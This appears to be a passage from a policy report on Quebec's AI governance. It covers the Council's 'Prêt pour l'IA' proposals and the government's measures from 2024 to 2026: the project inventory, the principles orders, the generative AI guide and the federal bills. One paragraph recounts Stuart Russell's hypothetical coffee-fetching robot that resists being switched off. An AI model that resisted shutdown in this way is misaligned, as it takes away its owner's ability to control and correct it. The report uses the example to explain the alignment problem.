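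"Prêt pour l'IA" bases the fund's minimum budget of 100 to 120 million dollars a year on American spending, scaled to Quebec's population. The US federal government awarded AI contracts worth 3.3 billion US dollars in 2022, or nearly 4.5 billion Canadian dollars at an exchange rate of about 1.35. Quebec's population is between 2.5 and 3 percent of that of the United States, which gives a figure close to 120 million.

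This calculation is a weak basis for a budget because the US government runs a very large military but few schools, whereas Quebec runs schools and hospitals and has no army. It gives a similar level of spending but doesn't estimate what Quebec's projects would cost or achieve. It also includes no separate amount for evaluation.

The fund's timing is another problem. RP-11 recommends that the government launch it immediately, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also say its projects should comply with the framework law, the new responsibility criteria and the participation plan, none of which existed in January 2024. The government could have solved this by paying first for low-risk projects, like those in the two towns, and withholding money for high-impact systems until the assessment and outside evaluation were in place.

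The government would also need skilled staff, but it struggles to match the starting salaries of 150,000 to 200,000 dollars that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite for recent graduates with a master's degree or doctorate in AI. Under RC-25, the government would speed up training and recruitment. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest new job categories and bonuses for people with key expertise, and they hope that ambitious public projects will attract specialists who want to do socially useful work.

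### What the Council asked of the research institutes

Much of Quebec's AI expertise was outside the government, in organisations it helped to fund. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe the main ones, as of January 2024, as follows.

| Organisation | Description |
|---|---|
| Mila | University research centre in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's large models, with about 1,000 researchers |
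| IVADO | Consortium for research, training and sharing knowledge, with a project on "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI |
| Obvia | Network of 260 researchers and 18 Quebec universities and colleges that studies the social effects of AI |
| CRIM | Centre for applied research in AI and information technology |
| Institut intelligence et données | Université Laval institute that supports work on AI and data in the Quebec City region |
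| Scale AI | Consortium of companies, universities and research centres that funds joint projects |
| Synchronex | Network of college technology transfer centres, several of which work on AI |

The Council wanted the government to mobilise Mila, Obvia, IVADO and others to develop the knowledge, tools and methods needed for responsible AI. On the technical side, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted researchers to reduce bias and energy use, make systems safer in rare situations, such as a deer appearing in front of a self-driving car, and make it harder for criminals to use AI for fraud or biological weapons.

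They also include alignment, the problem of making an AI system's actions match what its designers intend. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot that fetches coffee every morning might refuse to let its owner switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. The robot resists because its goal leaves out everything else the owner cares about, even though nobody gave it a goal of resisting.

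Other tasks would directly support regulation. The outside evaluations that the Council proposes need reliable methods, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy say that only good research can produce sound ways to evaluate and certify AI systems. They want lawyers and political scientists to help regulators make better decisions, and other social scientists to study AI's effects on privacy, work, democracy and culture. They also suggest that CRIM, IVADO, Mila, the Institut intelligence et données and the college centres could train instructors, who would then teach workers across Quebec.

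RP-6 recommends that the government invest "significantly" in the research, especially in the social sciences and humanities, but gives no amount. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue that existing funding, though large, let researchers address only a fraction of the problems.

The research workshop only partly supports RP-6. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, participants thought it more important to lengthen funding programmes than to increase the amounts. They suggested three to seven years for research across disciplines, but RP-6 does not mention duration. Support for the social sciences was stronger, and most participants stressed their importance. One estimated that they received only 1 percent of the state's investment in AI, although the dossier gives no source for the figure. Another said that some key Obvia researchers received a grant of just 5,600 dollars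 a year.

Many of the participants had an interest in larger budgets, so it is telling that they put longer programmes first.

### Computing power and a "CERN" for AI

Researchers also need computing power. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy point out that a few technology companies have far more of it than universities, governments or almost any other company. Without enough of it, neither researchers nor regulators can thoroughly test the companies' models for bias or security flaws.

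The first part of RP-8 is more support for the organisations that build Quebec's own infrastructure, such as Calcul Québec, which provides high-performance computing to researchers. The second is active support for the "CERN" for AI, an international research body with shared computers and a branch in Quebec. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy think such a body could develop AI for health or education without having to make a profit, and let researchers test the limits of large language models.

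"Prêt pour l'IA" acknowledges that the proposed international computing body would cost billions of dollars, which its members would share. Spreading the computers over several countries would keep the service running after a cyberattack or a natural disaster. The report cites Quebec's cold climate, which makes cooling cheaper, its hydroelectricity and its existing research community as advantages. But Quebec could not create the body alone, and the report does not estimate how much the province would have to contribute. Supporting Calcul Québec was a much more realistic first step, because the province could do so without waiting for other governments.

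### Should research institutes take part in regulation?

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's list of 17 bodies that might join the regulatory network includes none of these institutes. The list is not exhaustive, and they do not explain the omission. The institutes' lack of legal powers cannot be the whole reason, because several advisory bodies on the list have none either. Researchers could still take part through the transitional steering committee, which would include AI experts, or the permanent forum, which would include the AI sector.

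There are good reasons to limit the institutes' role in overseeing AI. They develop AI themselves, so the framework law would apply to them too. Many work with companies, and the Council recommends in RC-17 that researchers collaborate more closely with business. A company might hesitate to show its model to an institute that also works with a competitor. The institutes also depend on public money, so criticising a ministry's system would be awkward while they were asking the government for the funding increase in RP-6.

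Without the research institutes' help, a regulator might not understand the systems it regulates, because specialists are scarce and the state has trouble paying them. Excluding the institutes could also make the regulator more dependent on companies, which have an even stronger interest in the outcome. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier, participants suggested that researchers help develop audits of AI systems. The Conseil's dossier on the state mentions certification by AI scientists as one option.

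Institutes should probably develop tests and carry out evaluations, while the authority makes decisions about bans and penalties. Researchers would have to declare their funding and their links with companies. An institute that had helped a ministry build its benefits chatbot, for example, should not evaluate it. Quebec's field is small, so this rule could exclude some of the best-qualified people, and the government might sometimes have to hire evaluators from outside the province.

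## What Quebec did with the proposals, February 2024 to December 2026

The Quebec government responded to "Prêt pour l'IA" within a month, but mainly to the proposals about its own use of AI. Over the next two years, the MCN required public bodies to declare their AI projects, gave them a statement of principles and issued rules on generative AI. In its plan for 2024 to 2026, it did not commit to the framework law, without which the independent authority would have had nothing to enforce.

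### First reactions, February and March 2024

Éric Caire, then minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, announced the first measures on 29 February 2024, 24 days after the Council published its report. According to the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024), public bodies would have to declare every system, project or initiative that used AI. The ministry presented this requirement as its answer to RC-21, the call for a public register. Public bodies would also have to carry out any recommendation the ministry made on AI.

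Caire also presented a new centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation inside the MCN. The ministry linked it to the Council's recommendations on officials' digital skills and on planning strategic AI projects responsibly. The centre was to help the government set standards and objectives for each new project. The ministry's examples were better and more efficient services, lower costs, and a better experience for citizens, none of which directly concerns the rights of people a system might harm.

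The announcement did not mention the framework law, the authority, the steering committee or the "IA pour le Québec" fund. Sirois nevertheless praised Caire's leadership and called the measures another important step. This praise is weak evidence that the Council was satisfied, because the Council advises the economy minister and it would have been awkward for Sirois to criticise another minister in public.

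Obvia's *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024), a brief for public bodies published in March, recommended a Quebec law on AI to give companies legal certainty, and called for citizens to be involved in the process. In response to the worry that small firms could not afford to comply, Obvia said that researchers could help them analyse the effects of their products, and that a reputation for trustworthy AI would then help them sell those products.

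Obvia had a stake in this advice, because one of the 2023 consultation's co-leads came from the observatory and the brief urges the state to seek more help from researchers. BLG, the law firm that had warned of conflicts with other governments' rules, was less involved in the process and more sceptical.

### The inventory of AI projects

On 28 February, the day before the announcement, Caire had signed the order creating the new duty. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique used the declarations to build a dataset, the *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*, which it first published on 8 November 2024 and updates every year. Each entry gives a project's name, category, expected benefits and status, along with the public body responsible and its ministerial portfolio.

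This dataset is the closest Quebec has come to the register in RC-21, but it leaves out much of what the Council wanted. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had asked for a clear explanation of how each system works and what effects it has. The dataset has a field for benefits but none for risks. The ministry also leaves out cybersecurity projects and replaces the commercial names of products and suppliers with generic ones, for security reasons. A journalist who learned that a product was faulty could not use the dataset to find out which ministries had bought it.

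The dataset shows how quickly the government's use of AI has grown. The first two rows below come from CTV News' *AI projects speeding up across Quebec's public agencies*, a Canadian Press report from February 2026. The third comes from L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026), an interview with a senior MCN official.

| Date | AI projects declared | Public bodies declaring them | Projects per body |
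|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 168 | 65 | 2.6 |
| June 2025 | 258 | 83 | 3.1 |
| June 2026 | At least 434 | 156 | 2.8 |

Some of this growth may come from better reporting. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the number of projects rose by 68 percent, but the number of bodies declaring them rose by 88 percent. Some of the bodies declaring for the first time may have been using AI for years before they told the ministry.

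The MCN told the Canadian Press that AI tools had become more accessible and that clearer guidelines had made public bodies more confident about using AI. The Council had similarly told companies that clear rules help them innovate. But the guidelines the ministry emphasised date from December 2025, so they cannot explain the rise up to June 2025.

In June 2025, just over half of the projects were fully operational. The largest group was 81 tools for planning, prediction and decision support, followed by 68 chatbots and other assistants. CTV News reported that the education ministry uses one of the predictive tools to estimate the risk that pupils between the sixth grade and the end of secondary school will drop out. Such a tool could help a struggling child early, or lead teachers to expect less of a child it wrongly flags. Parents can learn from the dataset that the project exists and what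 benefits the ministry expects, but the dataset has no field for how often the tool's predictions are wrong.

### The 2024 statement of principles

On 27 June 2024, Caire signed an order that gave public bodies ten principles for using AI responsibly. *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024) did not require a new statute, because Quebec's existing law on managing information technology in public bodies allows the minister to set directions on principles and practices.

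The principles are respect for people and the rule of law, inclusion and equity, reliability, security, efficiency, sustainability, transparency, explainability, responsibility, and competence. They apply from the planning of a system to its withdrawal from service. They bind companies only indirectly, because each public body must make sure its suppliers and partners respect them. The statement also adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which partly meets the Council's request for precise definitions.

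Each principle comes with an example of how a public body could show that it complies. For security, it could get a written opinion from its information security staff and show that its protections match the risks. For explainability, it could describe how different inputs would have led to a different decision. If a system helped refuse someone a grant, for instance, officials might be able to tell the applicant what change to the application would have altered the result.

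These examples make the statement more practical than the Montreal Declaration. But a public body has wide discretion, because its efforts need only be proportionate to the risks and expected benefits, and it judges this itself. The order allows compliance checks under the information technology law but does not require them. It creates no penalties and gives citizens no new way to complain.

The Council had proposed much stronger measures: a framework law that bound companies as well as the state, and an independent authority to enforce it. Caire's order had the clear advantage of speed, coming less than five months after the report's publication.

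### The plan for 2024–2026: a directive, and a law "if required"

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN) next updated the measures that accompany the Integration Strategy. *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025) cites the Council's recommendations as one of its three sources, alongside the needs of public bodies and good practice in other governments. The table matches some of the Council's proposals with the closest measures.

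| Council's proposal | Closest measure | Continued from 2021–2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework law (RP-1) | Study how existing law applies to AI and, "if required", start work on proposals to change it | Yes |
| Directive and impact assessment (RC-22) | Propose a directive on responsibilities and automated decisions; develop a tool to assess risks and impacts | No |
| Transparency (RC-2) | Require public bodies to identify services that use AI, and images, video and audio made with generative AI | No |
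| Responsibility criteria for purchases and grants (RC-24) | Provide tools to assess the environmental impact of AI projects | No |
| Faster training and recruitment (RC-25) | Develop a training and awareness strategy for staff | No |

The third column shows that the measure closest to the framework law continued legal work the ministry had planned before the consultation began. The ministry argued that many laws could already apply to AI, including those on privacy, consumer protection and intellectual property, and that it had to keep studying them as knowledge of AI's effects improved. The governance group had examined many of the same issues in 2023 and concluded that Quebec needed a new law.

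The ministry still had reasons to wait, since it wanted to take account of AI laws that other governments had recently adopted, and the Council itself had advised Quebec to avoid contradicting rules elsewhere. But the plan did not specify what finding would make legislation necessary or when the ministry would decide.

The promised directive was closer to what the Council wanted. It would define who is responsible for AI in the administration and regulate its use, particularly in automated decisions. The ministry promised only to propose the directive, and its description did not mention evaluation by independent third parties or publication of the results, two of the Council's main additions to the federal model.

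Another measure could weaken the Council's plan for public purchasing. The ministry wanted to add more AI products to a government catalogue from which public bodies can buy without a call for tender, which would save officials time. But RC-24 would attach its ethical and social criteria to calls for tender, so they would not cover catalogue purchases unless the ministry applied the same criteria when it admitted suppliers.

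The Council's 2023 consultation also delayed another consultation. Under the Integration Strategy, the government was to consult citizens on the use of AI in public services, the subject of RC-23. According to the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, the government postponed this consultation to an unspecified date so that it would complement the Council's work.

### The new rules of December 2025

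Caire's successor, Gilles Bélanger, replaced the statement of principles on 3 December 2025. The new version, in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025), has twelve principles. One of the two additions is human supervision, especially of AI agents, which can act on their own. Public bodies must have ways to approve, correct or stop what a system does. For example, a public body might require an official to approve a payment before an AI agent sends it.

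The other addition concerns digital sovereignty. Public bodies must try to depend less on foreign suppliers and, where possible, favour Quebec or other Canadian companies whose products run on servers in Quebec. They should give priority to state-controlled computing centres, particularly for sensitive data, or justify using others. This partly advances the Council's aim of building Quebec's own infrastructure, but it governs purchasing and does not fund new computers.

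Bélanger also changed some existing principles. In 2024, the principle of responsibility stated only that using AI "entails" responsibility and requires proper controls. Since December 2025, public bodies have been entirely responsible for their systems' decisions and effects, even when the systems act autonomously.

The new version weakens the principle of transparency. The 2024 version required public bodies to inform people clearly of the nature and scope of AI systems and of when they were using them. The new one requires them only to inform people clearly that they use such systems, so a short notice on a website might be enough.

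In the same month, the MCN published its measures on generative AI. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Guide d'application des mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) explains how public bodies should apply them. The head of each body approves a governance framework and, with it, the choice of the people who can authorise a system. Staff then go through six steps:

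1. Assess how ready the organisation is to use AI.
2. Document the need and the data involved.
3. Rank possible projects, taking legal, security and ethical risks into account.
4. Analyse each type of risk in depth and plan how to reduce it.
5. Ask the designated person to approve the analysis.
6. Review the risks for as long as the system is in use.

The guide contains both obligations and recommendations. For instance, a public body must obtain a security opinion and keep data in Quebec or in a jurisdiction with equivalent protection, unless it can justify an exception to the data rule. During development, it must train staff, but the guide only recommends testing the system's robustness. This is odd, because the statement of principles requires public bodies to verify that their systems are reliable.

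The guide also recommends trying generative AI on internal tasks, where possible, before using it to serve the public. In the earlier example, officials would use the benefits chatbot first, so they could catch its mistakes before an applicant relied on them.

Throughout this process, the body that wants the system also judges whether its risks are acceptable. The Council had seen the need for outsiders to evaluate high-impact systems, but the six steps do not include outside evaluation. The guide does go further than the federal directive that the Council took as its model, by covering every project that uses generative AI, including chatbots that only provide information.

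However, the guide excludes predictive systems and other AI that does not generate content, so it would not normally cover the tool that estimates which pupils will drop out. The statement of principles applies to all AI, but it is less detailed. The guide, which contains the ministry's most detailed instructions, leaves out many of the tools in the largest category of the ministry's inventory. The promised directive on automated decisions would be the obvious place to cover these tools.

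### The federal gap and the call for a Quebec strategy

While Quebec was writing rules for its own administration, Bill C-27, the federal plan to regulate companies, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. This removed the objection that a Quebec framework law would duplicate the federal one, and strengthened the Council's argument for acting.

The federal government returned to the subject on 10 June 2026, when it introduced Bill C-34. According to L'Écho de Laval's *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA* (2026), the bill would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it a first step whose effectiveness would depend heavily on the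 details. The governance group had made much the same point about C-27.

Even if Parliament passed C-34, the bill would not address much of the Council's agenda. Employers' hiring software and ministries' predictive models are not chatbots, so Quebec would still have to deal with the risks that the Council identified in them.

A week after the federal government introduced C-34, a committee that advises the Quebec government on French-language culture urged it to adopt an AI strategy. In L'Écho de Laval's *Québec a besoin de sa propre stratégie sur l'IA, conclut un comité* (2026), Patrick Taillon, a law professor on the committee, argued that Quebec should act in areas that federal policy had left open. Véronique Guèvremont, another law professor on the committee, worried that chatbots give too little visibility to works in French. The problem already existed on older platforms, where French-language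 titles made up only 8.5 percent of the 10,000 songs Quebecers listened to most in 2023.

The committee had more success than the Council in getting a law passed. Its first report, from January 2024, led the following year to Bill 109, on making French-language cultural content easier to find online. But the government was to set the main requirements by regulation, including how much French-language content platforms must offer, and had not done so by June 2026. The Council's framework law would also have relied on later regulations. The delay after Bill 109 suggests that passing such a law may be easier than adopting its regulations, and it supports the governance group's complaint that C-27 had set no deadline for the regulations.

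### A senior official's defence, and the Council's position in 2026

In August 2026, Jonathan Kelly, the MCN's assistant deputy minister for partnerships and AI, defended the government's record in an interview with La Presse Canadienne, saying that Quebec was "in action" on AI and pointing to the 434 projects. The number of projects is good evidence that public bodies were trying to use AI, but it does not show how well the projects worked or how carefully anyone had supervised them.

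According to Kelly, the government had planned to put a generative chatbot on Québec.ca, the main website for public services, but dropped the launch after a 2024 experiment showed that the chatbot's error rate was too high. L'Écho de Laval reported that the government chose to let officials use such tools first, for example to find answers more quickly in a call centre. Each public body will decide when to offer its own chatbot to citizens, and Kelly gave no date.

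This decision counts in the government's favour. Officials tested a risky system, found that it did not work well enough and did not release it to the public, even without an independent authority. But the public learned of the decision only in July 2026, when La Presse Canadienne revealed it. Publishing evaluations, as the Council proposed, would have let other public bodies, such as municipalities, learn from the failure much sooner.

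The results of other tests were also hard to obtain. *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2026), from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), records a June 2026 request for the conclusions of three pilot projects that the ministry had announced on 29 February 2024. The projects included a chatbot to guide users of the government's open data site and a system to automate the billing of some suppliers. That someone filed a formal request more than two years later suggests the ministry had not published the results prominently.

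The MCN did give a research institute a larger role in testing. On 21 August 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced an agreement under which its Institut intelligence et données would help set up a secure test bench for AI in public services, with funding of 2.1 million dollars over two years. The agreement applies, on a small scale, the idea that researchers should help the state test AI. The Council had wanted at least 100 million dollars a year for its AI fund, which would have paid for whole projects as well as experiments.

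The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, meanwhile, had turned mainly to encouraging the adoption of AI. In its section on AI, the Council's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026) describes a directory of more than 700 AI organisations, training for municipalities and a podcast. It also mentions the consultation and the recommendations of "Prêt pour l'IA", but not what the government did with them. By contrast, it credits the Council's April 2024 report on business research with inspiring a new tax credit. The Council would probably have mentioned a framework law or a new authority if there had been one.

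The Council and the post of chief innovator still existed in May 2026, when Sirois gave his views on a survey of business innovation in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Accélérer le Québec innovant* (2026). Quebec held a general election that October, in the last year of the Integration Strategy. The new government can change the statement of principles by ministerial order, as Bélanger did, but it would need the National Assembly to pass the framework law.
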